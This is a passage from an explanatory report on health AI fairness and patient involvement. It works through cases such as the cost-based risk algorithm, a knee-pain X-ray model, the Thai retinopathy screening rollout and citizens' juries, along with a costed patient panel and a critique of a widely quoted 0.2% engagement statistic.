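People often quote a different figure from this study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black. That rise comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, and none of the new models came close to 46.5%.

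The people who found the problem worked in medicine, public health and health policy and at a business school, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They needed to know that Black patients receive less care for the same illness, a disparity researchers had recognised for at least two decades. They also needed health records alongside the scores, which outsiders can rarely get.

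A health services researcher on the manufacturer's team could probably have predicted the problem, and the manufacturer had the data to check. But many knowledgeable people had also chosen to predict cost. Hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A team that knows about unequal access to care may still miss the problem unless someone has the job of comparing the target with another measure of need.

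Clinical judgement at the end of the process did not make up for the poorly chosen target either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues do not blame the demographics of the manufacturer's team. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, open with the same case and argue that the shortage of women and minority researchers in machine learning directly contributes to unfair algorithms. Their example is software that struggles to detect Black faces, probably because its training images mostly showed white people. This is evidence of a problem with the data, but it does not show that a different team would have chosen better images.

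### Pain that the standard grade missed

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who worked on the cost study, also worked on a 2021 study of knee pain. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Stress or other factors outside the knee may make the pain worse, or the standard way of reading the X-ray may miss some of the damage.

Radiologists usually grade the severity of knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. This grade would be an obvious outcome for a model to predict, since hospitals hold far more X-rays with a radiologist's reading than with a record of the patient's pain. A model trained to predict the grade would also miss anything the grade leaves out.

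The researchers instead trained their model to predict patients' reported pain. They used data from a study of 4,172 US patients who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it and had answered questions about pain in each knee. They trained the model on X-rays from 2,877 of these patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

They first measured the gap in pain scores between Black patients and everyone else. Then they measured how much of the gap remained among patients with the same severity, based on either the radiologists' grade or the model's prediction.

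| Adjustment for severity | Remaining racial gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Model trained on reported pain | 6.1 | 43% |

The model explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The interval is wide because the grade explained so little. The model also explained 32% of the gap between lower-income patients and others, compared with 16% for the grade.

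The model's only input was the X-ray, so it had no direct information about stress or loneliness. It could in theory have inferred a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients, but its predictions also correlated with pain among patients of the same race. This is fairly good evidence that some of the unexplained pain comes from the knee.

More than half of the racial gap remained, though, and the model accounted for only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the model was using. They calculated that using its score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%, but they had no data on whether those patients would benefit.

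In this study, the diversity of the training data mattered. A model trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on mixed sets of the same size. The researchers did not examine whether their own backgrounds made a difference.

Other researchers had already documented the gap in pain. This team's contribution was to question the measure of severity, which required knowing where the grade came from and being willing to treat patients' reports as evidence about their knees. A team of programmers and radiologists might easily have accepted the grade as the truth because it is the clinical standard. A pain specialist or a patient with a "mild" X-ray and severe pain would have had more reason to question it. Even then, the team would have needed a dataset that included patients' reports of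 their knee pain.

### Dark rooms and slow connections

A model with a sensible target can also fail to meet people's needs. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Around 2020, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. A Google model could identify the eye disease in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

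For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the system. The visits took place over eight months, according to Google's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

The system rejected pictures that were too dark or blurred, a reasonable precaution because a poor picture can hide disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The system also had to upload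 each picture, and one nurse said that a slow connection one morning meant they could screen only ten patients in two hours.

Accuracy on usable pictures doesn't reflect what happens to patients whose pictures are rejected. Abràmoff and colleagues recommend a measure called population-achieved sensitivity, which accounts for access to a test as well as the test's ability to find disease. In an invented example, 100 people at a clinic have the disease, and the system rejects the pictures of 20 of them. It finds the disease in 90% of the other 80, or 72 people. If half of those with rejected pictures travel to a specialist, who diagnoses all of them, the total is 82. If none of them travels, it stays at 72, even though the system's accuracy on usable pictures is the same.

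In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later report from Thailand, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred, but this figure combines people with eye disease, people with poor vision and people whose pictures the system couldn't grade.

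Google's researchers identified the obstacles by visiting the clinics, but the nurses already knew about the problems with lighting and internet connections. The specialists were less able to notice them because most worked elsewhere and received the pictures by email or instant message. The nurses also had their own purpose in mind for the system. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one said), and they hoped the AI would back them up.

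A team that included one of these nurses would probably have pointed out the problems with lighting and extra journeys before the trial began. The nurses knew about these problems from working in the clinics, so a Thai engineer who had never worked in one might have missed them too. Beede and colleagues recommend observation and interviews before wide deployment, and make no claim about the developers' demographics. Google responded to their findings by changing the study's rules so that a specialist reviewed each ungradable picture alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

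### Which groups to compare

The cost study's researchers found the disparity because they chose to compare Black and White patients. For many systems, the important comparison is harder to guess. A developer interviewed for a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues asked, "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?"

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024 to see which groups researchers compare. They found that 90% of the studies used demographic labels, most often sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socioeconomic labels such as income or insurance, 14% used clinical ones such as a disease, and 5% used technical or institutional ones such as the make of scanner. None compared groups by disability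 or English proficiency. These percentages are rough because the review covered one database and only papers that used the phrase "bias mitigation".

Mahamadou and colleagues asked 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care. One question was whether the tool might harm some groups more than others, and the answers included groups that a standard check by race, sex and age would have missed.

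| Tool | Groups at possible risk | Who named them |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert, which flags blood tests that are unlikely to show a change | Patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis, or with low platelet counts | Clinicians |
| HeartRead, which looks for a rare heart muscle disease in heart tracings | Young Black athletes | A developer |
| SendOff, which predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English | A clinician and patients |
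| SendOff | Uninsured, homeless or poor patients | Patients, clinicians and developers |
| SendOff | Patients from outside Stanford | A patient |
| SendOff | Frail patients and those with diabetes, weak immunity or mental illness | A developer |

Much of this is specialist knowledge. Blood results fluctuate more in dialysis patients, so LabAlert may not work well for them. A heart tracing that would suggest disease in someone of northern European descent can be normal in a young Black athlete. The point about English is easier for a non-specialist to see, since patients who can't read their discharge instructions may take their medicines incorrectly and end up back in hospital. But the model can't learn this if nobody records patients' language.

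Developers named some of the groups themselves, so the study doesn't show that only outsiders can find them. It also doesn't link people's answers to their ethnicity or gender. The table mostly lists concerns rather than findings, because Mahamadou and colleagues did not measure how the tools performed for any of the groups. The developer of SendOff did say that earlier versions had worked less well for frail patients and the other groups in that row.

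A 2025 evaluation by Brown-Mulry and colleagues found that a breast-screening AI cleared by US regulators was fair across race, ethnicity and age, but performed worse for some groups defined by features of the breast image or the disease. A check limited to demographics would have missed those differences. Clinical and demographic comparisons can also support each other, since improving a model's performance for women with dense breasts reduced disparities for Black patients.

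Adding groups, however, can leave too few patients in some of them for a precise estimate. The invented model finds three of the ten walk-in patients who need extra care, but the 95% confidence interval for that 30% runs from about 7% to 65%. Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs 11 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. It makes sense for the team to decide in advance which groups it has a specific reason to worry about, and to collect more data on the small ones.

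Some group labels are also missing or inconsistent. In *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024) note that most US health insurers don't collect characteristics such as race. Without such data, developers can look for clusters of patients for whom the model makes many errors and treat those as groups, but someone still has to work out who these patients are. Even when race is recorded, small changes in how developers define racial categories can double the measured disparity, according to research cited in the paper.

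Developers can compare a model's results across groups without having the model use group labels, such as race, in its predictions. People disagree about whether it should use them, as they have over the race term in kidney-function equations. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk report that patients may prefer systems that ignore race and gender, while clinicians sometimes consider this information necessary for an accurate diagnosis.

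### Testing a proposed target

Before the team in the invented network commits to a target, it could test each candidate in five steps.

1. Write down what the managers want to know, what the target records, and every step between the two. For medical bills to reflect need, a sick patient has to seek care, receive it, and receive it from a provider whose bills reach the network.
2. At each step, look for patients who drop out or whose measurements are less reliable. Silcox warns that developers who keep only complete records tend to lose people with poor access to care. She also mentions pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, which work less well on darker skin.
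3. For each gap, find someone who would know about it, and ask them while the target can still change.
4. Compare the target with a second measure of need that has different weaknesses. Patients with the same score should be about equally ill in every group.
5. Train a model on each candidate and compare the patients it picks. If the lists differ a lot, the managers are choosing between patients and should be able to defend their choice.

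The first three steps might produce a table like this one.

| Target | What it measures | Missing or distorted for | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | Care that the network paid for | Walk-in patients, and anyone who puts off care | Billing staff, health services researchers |
| Emergency admissions | Crises that led to a hospital stay | People who avoid hospital or go to one outside the network | Emergency nurses, patients |
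| Number of chronic conditions | Illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded | Walk-in patients, whose diagnoses are in the free clinic's records | The free clinic's nurse |
| Patients' own rating of their health | How ill people feel | People who don't get the survey or can't read it | Patients, interpreters |

The number of chronic conditions was the target that worked best for Black patients in the 2019 study. It would fail here because it worked for patients who received care at the hospital that held their records.

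For the fourth step, the team could ask the free clinic's nurse and a nurse from the network to judge the needs of 50 walk-in patients and 50 regular patients. The nurses would need the patients' permission to see both sets of records, and they shouldn't see the model's scores. If walk-in patients score lower than regular patients whom the nurses consider equally ill, the target is poor. If every candidate target fails this way, the network could set aside some of its 110 places for patients whom the free clinic refers directly.

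## Involving patients and communities: who, when and with how much say

To test its targets, the clinic network has to ask patients what its records leave out. Its managers need to decide which patients to ask, how early to ask them, and what to do if the answers are unwelcome. If they decide badly, they could meet with patients for a year without changing the model.

### Who speaks for whom

The network's model will affect patients, the relatives who look after them, and local residents who may need the clinics one day. These groups know different things. A daughter who sorts her father's pills may know better than he does how often he misses one. Residents know less about living with an illness, but they have less personal stake in who gets on the list. Patient organisations have heard from many more people than any one patient has, though they have their own funders and campaigns to consider.

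Organisers of a citizens' jury use a lottery to choose a small group that mirrors the population, give it time and information, and ask it for recommendations. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* that, because the group resembles the population, its recommendations are supposed to represent what the wider public would say if everyone had the same chance to learn about the issue and discuss it.

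People can also have a mandate, like the head of a patient organisation whose members can vote her out. Patients with lived experience often have no mandate and weren't chosen by lottery. One person who has used the free clinic can tell its managers that records go missing, but not what the other 99 walk-in patients want.

Lotteries can miss small groups. If the managers drew ten panel members at random from their 1,000 patients, the chance of drawing no walk-in patients would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). With 30 members it would still be about 4%. The managers could avoid this by reserving places for walk-in patients. Three or four places would be better than one, since a lone walk-in patient may find it hard to disagree with nine other people.

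The people who accept an invitation also differ from those who don't. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury for which recruiters wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people responded (1.8%). The recruiters selected jurors from them to match the population's age, gender, ancestry, education and location, but the jurors probably cared more about the subject than most Australians do. The organisers also excluded anyone who couldn't speak English in a group. This is understandable for a long discussion in English, but it leaves out one of the groups that people at Stanford worried about.

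### Before, during or after design

Before the managers choose a problem, patients could tell them that evening appointments would help more than phone calls. During design, patients can still influence what the model predicts, what data it uses and which groups are compared. Once the model is built, the main decisions left are how staff use its scores, how invitations are sent and whether to use the model at all. The developers could still retrain it, but they may be reluctant to because they have already spent their money and the model has tested well.

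Even very early involvement may start after someone has made the biggest decision. *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement* (Smith, Keast and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop about a grant application for AI that prescribes exercise to people with long-term illnesses. The seven participants pointed out that access to health coaches, who were part of the plan, varies a lot between GP practices. One participant had followed wrong advice from a coach on a health app and become more ill. The researchers then set up a panel to comment on drafts, and logged each change to the proposal with the reason for it. However, they had arrived with the idea of AI exercise software and a product to demonstrate, so the participants could improve the project but had little chance of replacing it with, say, a free walking group.

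### Degrees of say

The managers could give patients any of four degrees of say.

- In a consultation, the team asks for opinions and then decides. Patients may reveal a problem that nobody on the team knew about, but the team is free to ignore them. For example, the coalition National Voices has informed the work of the UK's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to the medicines regulator, the MHRA.
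- In co-design, patients and developers work together on the system itself, for instance on the wording of invitations or the facts that the model uses. This can prevent a lot of bad details, but it usually leaves the purpose and the budget alone.
- When decisions are shared, patients have votes on the body that makes them. Bazzano, Mantsios and colleagues (2025), in *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, recommend oversight committees on which community members sit with ethicists, data scientists and public health experts. Community members can then change a target, but only if the choice of target reaches the committee and they aren't outvoted.
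- With a veto, patients can stop a system or a use of their data. They can't improve a model just by blocking it, though developers who know about the veto have a strong reason to listen earlier.

Many projects use a similar scale from the International Association for Public Participation. It runs from "inform", where people only receive information, through "consult", "involve" and "collaborate" to "empower", where they set the priorities. A single label for a whole project can mislead, because patients might share decisions about a leaflet but have no say over what the model predicts.

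### AI-Multiply: public members inside the project

AI-Multiply is a UK project, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), that uses AI and routine health records to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its involvement work using surveys, feedback forms and logs. *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues, 2025) reports a social scientist's observations of the project's meetings. Researchers and public members from the project worked on both papers, so these are insiders' accounts.

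Senior researchers talked to 42 people before the main grant began. The project then recruited 30 people from across the UK who had several health conditions or cared for someone who did, and about 20 of them stayed active. Public members attended team and steering meetings and made up most of the group that managed public involvement. Two of them, one who knew about AI and one who knew about data, joined the weekly data engineering meetings, although some researchers worried at first that they would disrupt the technical discussion.

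A charity in East London recruited another 22 people through its work with communities that include people with limited English. Neither paper evaluates this second group, so the published evidence leaves out the people researchers find hardest to reach.

The main obstacle was the data. When the researchers asked what AI should predict, public members suggested quality of life, independence and periods of wellness. Health records contain almost nothing about these, and the researchers were working with outcomes such as death and readmission to hospital. One session stopped completely because of this. Public members were also surprised that records from dentists, pharmacists and specialists weren't linked.

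The researchers responded with a traffic-light system that showed which suggestions the data could support. This was honest and probably spared people some wasted effort, but the data still lacked the missing outcomes. To predict quality of life, the researchers would have had to survey patients about it, which a team needs to plan and budget for before its grant starts.

Timing was another obstacle. The managing group realised that junior researchers were making many of the everyday choices about data, models and results, so it set up hour-long sessions twice a month where those researchers could present unfinished work. The sessions began nearly halfway through the funding period. By then the project team had made many decisions, including what its models would predict, some of them with little or no public involvement.

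The sessions changed some details of the research. One researcher added heavy drinking and smoking to his analysis. Another decided to compare his language model with existing risk scores after a public member asked what advantage it had over them. A third changed an analysis of kidney disease after a discussion of how it differs from normal ageing. Eight of the 11 researchers who filled in surveys said the session would definitely influence their work, though neither paper tests whether the changes improved the models. The sessions also had limits. When someone asked about the definition of having multiple conditions, the researcher with the language model said he had taken it from the clinicians on the team, none of whom seems to have been there to discuss it.

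Other problems are common in meetings of any kind. A few confident people did much of the talking, and some members never heard what happened to their suggestions. In a session on psoriasis, questions about the disease took so long that the researcher never got to her plans. The organisers then capped attendance at ten, which helped the discussion but meant turning people away.

The two papers disagree about the data engineering meetings, which each public member could attend only every other week, partly because of the budget. Thompson and colleagues call this arrangement sustainable and effective. Reynolds and colleagues describe a meeting earlier in the project where members complained that the patient voice was intermittent and that nobody could tell in advance which meetings would matter. Both accounts may be right, since the two members later shared notes and went on to help write papers.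 But someone who attends only half the meetings will probably still miss some decisions.

### The Canadian diabetes project: 90 minutes after the models were built

Researchers in Canada had used one province's health records to build two models, one to predict who will develop type 2 diabetes and the other to predict its complications. In 2023 they received funding to put both into use in Peel, an Ontario region where diabetes is common, particularly among South Asian, Arab, African and Hispanic residents. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team then looked for principles to guide its work with the community.

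The team started with a quick scan of the literature. It found 27 papers, judged six relevant and drew ten principles from them: trust, power-sharing, empowerment, value alignment, equity, codesign, transparency, education, early engagement and accountability.

In May 2024 it held a 90-minute workshop during a full-day project meeting. The 30 people who attended were:

- six patients and carers
- two representatives of community organisations
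- three leaders from the local public health department
- four health care providers
- twelve members of the project team
- three representatives of the funder

Half the people in the room worked for the project or its funder. The team gave each patient, carer and community representative a gift card worth 150 Canadian dollars and paid their travel costs.

Participants first wrote down their own thoughts on questions such as who the community is, a standard way to stop confident speakers from setting the direction. They then ranked the principles on their phones, discussed the result and put up sticky notes with ideas for applying it. The top six, in order, were trust, equity, accountability, transparency, codesign and value alignment. Participants had agreed that other principles already covered education and early engagement, so only power-sharing and empowerment were dropped entirely.

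At most six of the 23 people who took part in the ranking were patients or carers, and the paper doesn't report how each group voted.

Abejirinde and colleagues acknowledge that patients and community partners did not help define the problem or develop the models. The models may still be good, and the team reports that their predictions are well calibrated across sex, ethnicity, immigration status and deprivation. But nobody had asked the people of Peel whether they would rather have diabetes predictions or, for instance, cheaper healthy food.

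The team places its workshop at the "involve" and "collaborate" levels of the participation scale. This seems fair for the choice of principles, but the participants didn't collaborate on the models. The team now plans a community advisory group to help deploy and evaluate the models. One workshop participant said codesign has no "points of no return", and the advisory group could test this by asking the team to change or withdraw a model.

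### Citizens' juries

Juries are better suited to general questions about values and rules than to the details of one model. The Australian jury considered when, if ever, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. It lasted 18 days, three of them in person, and each juror received 1,015 Australian dollars. Four experts recorded talks and checked one another's drafts. After questioning the experts, the jurors wrote recommendations in their own words and kept the 15 that at least 24 of them supported. The first was a national charter for health AI under independent governance.

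A jury can also show that professionals have misjudged the public. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two British juries of 18 members each. The jurors chose between three hypothetical systems, the most accurate of which did not explain its decisions. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose that system for diagnosing strokes and 33 for matching donated kidneys to patients, but only eight chose it for a decision in criminal justice. Professionals often assume that patients care more about explanations than these votes suggest. However, the organisers had set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the jurors might have voted differently if the gain in accuracy had been tiny.

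The main weakness of juries is that nobody has to follow their recommendations. Frost and colleagues checked the Australian jury against 77 criteria and found evidence that it met 67. They thought the organisers could have done better at engaging decision-makers and explaining how the recommendations would be used. Three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury, so they may have been generous.

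In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people called for strong legislation and regulation of AI in healthcare (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025). The jurors made 25 recommendations over 12 weeks, but Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, rates the exercise only as "involve", the middle of the participation scale.

### When a community governs its own data

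Indigenous peoples have a different kind of claim to a say in research than the general public does, because they are nations with their own governments. Individual consent doesn't fully protect a nation, since research on some members can affect all of them. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, many of whom understood it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 and returned the samples.

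*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. First Nations in Canada use a related set called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Both include control, which an advisory panel lacks. Under these principles, developers who wanted to train a model on a nation's health records would need the nation's permission, which it could refuse. They would also have to explain what the model was for and ask again if the purpose changed.

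*An example of governance for AI in health services from Aotearoa New Zealand* (Whittaker, Dobson and colleagues, 2023) describes how a public health service set up a process for reviewing proposed AI tools. The service made the voice of Māori a priority in this process, as part of honouring the Treaty of Waitangi. This gives Māori a say inside the health service, but less power than they would have if a Māori body controlled the data.

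| Form | Health AI example | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | AI-Multiply | The many choices that come up during design | Members rely on the team to tell them about decisions in time |
| Workshop | Canadian diabetes project | Quick ideas and warnings | The team sets the agenda, and there is little time to follow anything up |
| Citizens' jury | Australian jury | General rules and questions of value | Decision-makers can ignore it |
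| Community governance of data | New Zealand health service (partial) | Setting conditions on data or refusing its use | The community needs legal control and its own technical advice |

A standing panel is probably the best choice for the clinic network, because the managers will face many small decisions over several months. Before choosing the problem, they might also hold a workshop at the free clinic for people who would never join a panel.

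### What a ten-person panel costs

Current UK rates indicate the likely cost. The NIHR raised its rates by 10% in December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *NIHR increases payment rates for public involvement in research*. The *Honoraria and Expenses Policy* (2026) of HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, follows these rates and covers preparation time. It offers £87.50 for a meeting of up to two hours plus two hours of preparation, including £5 for costs such as internet and printing.

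The table uses HDR UK's rates for members' time. It uses £38 an hour for replacement care, the maximum in Centre for Care's *Why we updated our co-production payment rates and what it means* (2026). The other prices are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six meetings with preparation | 10 people × 6 × £87.50 | £5,250 |
| One two-hour introduction to AI | 10 people × £60 | £600 |
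| Comments by email, four times | 10 people × 4 × £32.50 | £1,300 |
| Replacement carers for two members | 2 × 7 sessions × 3 hours × £38 | £1,596 |
| Childcare for two members | 2 × 7 sessions × 3 hours × £15 | £630 |
| Interpreter for one member | 7 sessions × 2 hours × £50 | £700 |
| Two meetings in person | Travel £500, rooms and food £600 | £1,100 |
| Coordinator, one day a week | 20% of £45,000 | £9,000 |
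| Two developers, four hours per session | 2 × 7 × 4 hours × £40 | £2,240 |
| **Total for the year** | | **£22,416** |

Payments to members make up about a third of the total, and staff time makes up half. A team that budgets only for payments will have nobody to send out papers in time or to tell members what happened to their suggestions. The total doesn't include translating the papers, and the member who needs an interpreter can't prepare without a translation.

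Some organisations pay more. The Centre for Care offers £120 for half a day plus £8 for costs, which would raise the cost of the meetings in the table by £2,430. A member who chairs should also get more. *Payments Expenses and Costings Guidance*, from the London children's hospital GOSH, gives £330, twice the ordinary daily rate, for chairing and other all-day work that needs a lot of preparation.

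If AI-Multiply's weekly data meetings last an hour, sending both public members every week would add 52 attendances a year and cost an extra £1,690 at HDR UK's rate.

The timing and form of payment can matter as much as the amount. HDR UK normally refunds expenses afterwards, against receipts. MRC's *Guidance on payment for public partners*, from another UK research funder, allows payment in advance for people who can't afford to wait. This would suit many walk-in patients better. The guidance also allows payments to charities whose staff contribute as part of their jobs, if both sides agree the terms beforehand. GOSH warns that payments for time, including vouchers, count as income and can affect welfare benefits. Someone on Employment and Support Allowance has to report the work before starting and can earn up to £195.50 a week. Members should therefore be free to accept less or nothing,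 and should be told about this before the first meeting.

### Participation without power

Some researchers worry that involvement often makes a project look legitimate while the same people stay in charge. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much participation in AI is work, such as labelling images, which people often do for little or no pay or credit. In a consultation, a company can collect people's ideas, keep the profits and cite the meeting as proof of public support. Participation as justice would need lasting relationships in which people have real influence.

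Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that organisations can co-opt participation and that it cannot solve every problem. One of their more hopeful examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings to build speech technology for its own language and kept control of the recordings. The project started from a need the community had, unlike most health AI projects, which start from one that developers have identified.

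This criticism applies fairly well to the Canadian workshop, because the models were already complete and power-sharing didn't make the final list. To its credit, the team reported this openly and never presented the workshop as approval of the models.

One reply to the critics is that people can have influence without formal power. Public members of AI-Multiply had no veto, but researchers still changed the inputs and comparisons in their analyses after talking to them. However, the researchers' views mostly prevailed on which outcomes to predict, where the two groups disagreed most.

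A fair, open process doesn't oblige anyone to carry out a citizens' jury's recommendations. Supporters might argue that it still gives the recommendations a legitimacy of their own, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

A more practical reply is that developers who wait until they can share power fully will make every decision alone in the meantime. Some participants also value the exchange itself. After the psoriasis session, several were glad to have learned about the disease and talked about their experiences, while others were frustrated that they had not affected the research. A modest consultation is worth having if the organisers present it as a consultation. Anyone can check how much say participants had by asking which decision they could have changed and who could have overruled them.

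### Rules for disagreement

Patients will disagree with each other, and a panel without a rule for handling disagreement will tend to follow its most confident members. The Australian jury required 24 votes for a recommendation, so any five of the 28 jurors in the final deliberations could block one. The jury also reported dissent. One juror objected to making varied training data compulsory, because specialised datasets might serve minority groups better. Carter and colleagues point out that both sides wanted fairness but differed on how to achieve it.

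A high threshold favors whoever prefers the default. Suppose the network's panel has four walk-in patients and six regular ones, and a proposal needs eight votes to pass. The four want to set aside ten of the 110 places for patients whom the free clinic refers, and the six don't. The proposal fails and the existing list stays, so the six get what they want with fewer than eight votes. If the places were already set aside, the six would need eight votes to remove them, and the four would win. The managers therefore need to choose the default as carefully as the threshold, and there is a good case for a default that protects the group the model serves worst.

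Patients' wishes can also conflict with clinical evidence. Suppose the panel asks the developers to leave out records of drug use because patients fear that staff will judge them. The developers test this and find that the model now identifies 75 of the 100 patients in need instead of 84. The panel can't settle by vote whether that result is correct, but it has a strong claim to decide whether the privacy is worth missing nine more patients, because that is a question of values. Some of those nine, however, may have no one on the panel to speak for them.

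The rule might say that the panel's decision stands unless a test shows that it would cause the model to miss more than five extra patients in need. In that case, the network's medical director would decide and give the panel written reasons. Five is arbitrary, and the managers and the panel might reasonably choose another number. They should agree on the number before anyone runs the test, because afterwards both sides will know which one suits them.

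## How often communities are involved and what it has changed

Few health AI teams report anything like the clinic network's panel. The most quoted figure is that 0.2% of health AI papers involve communities. Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, calculated it from searches of three medical databases up to January 2023. The figure doesn't measure how often developers consult patients, though people often use it to show that developers almost never do.

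### Where the 0.2% comes from

The reviewers looked for papers whose title or abstract contained "community" or "rural", a word beginning with "engage" or "involve", and either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". They found 45 papers after removing duplicates from 86 hits. They rejected 18 after reading the abstracts and six more after reading the full text, which left 21.

To estimate the total number of health AI papers, they ran a second search without the community words and got 20,791 hits. They assumed that duplicates were as common as in the first search:

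20,791 × 45 / 86 ≈ 10,880

21 / 10,880 ≈ 0.2%

The numerator and denominator of this fraction aren't quite comparable, because Loftus and colleagues rejected more than half of the 45 papers as unsuitable but describe no similar check on the 10,880. If the same share of those were unsuitable, about 5,080 would remain and the fraction would be 0.4%. That is still tiny, so this mismatch is a less serious problem than what they counted.

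In the paper, "community" means settings outside academic hospitals. A study qualified if it used data from such settings, or if patients, staff or managers from them helped to design or test the tool. All 21 studies used data from these settings. One analysed 158,714 tweets from US state Medicaid agencies and the organisations that manage Medicaid care. Another predicted varicose veins from UK Biobank records, and several recruited healthy local people to compare with patients. Using such data can make a model work better for ordinary patients, but it doesn't give anyone a say in the model.

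Only one of the 21 studies included community stakeholders in the design. That study's model searches children's medical records for signs of abuse, and the stakeholders were community paediatricians and county child protection services. Loftus and colleagues do not mention families among them.

The search would also have missed a lot of real involvement, because researchers use different terms for it in different places. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion paper to a guideline for trial protocols, lists "patient and public involvement" as common in the UK, "patient engagement" in North America and mainland Europe, and "consumer involvement" in Australia. None of these terms contains "community" or "rural", and neither does "co-design". Thompson and colleagues use the British term for AI-Multiply, so a search like this one could easily miss that project, even though its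 public members attended the weekly data meetings.

The 0.2% figure is therefore too high as a measure of patients' influence in the papers counted, and probably too low as an estimate for the whole field.

### A misquotation

The figure changes in the retelling in *Dr. Nabila El-Bassel* (Columbia's Social Intervention Group, 2026). El-Bassel writes that fewer than 0.2% of the 10,880 articles included "any form of community engagement", and that over 99% of health innovations were created "without consulting the people most affected by them".

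The first statement is an understandable mistake, because Loftus and colleagues write in their summary that 21 articles "described community involvement". The second doesn't follow, because researchers can consult patients every week and still leave certain words out of their abstract. El-Bassel's wording also suggests that the remaining fraction of a percent did consult the people affected, but 20 of those 21 studies only used data.

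More accurately, Loftus and colleagues found 21 studies that used data from outside academic hospitals, among an estimated 10,880 health AI papers. One of the 21 involved professionals from those settings in its design. El-Bassel's argument that patients should help develop health AI doesn't depend on the number.

### Newer counts

Three later reviews are more useful because the reviewers used a reporting checklist with an item on patient and public involvement. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, 2025) covers the 15 most recent papers on each of cancer diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. *Performance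 of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that extract facts from breast cancer pathology reports.

| Review | Publication dates of the studies | Studies | Studies that reported on involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley and colleagues | February 2024 to January 2025 | 45 | 0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) |
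| Shankar and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 9 | 1 at most |

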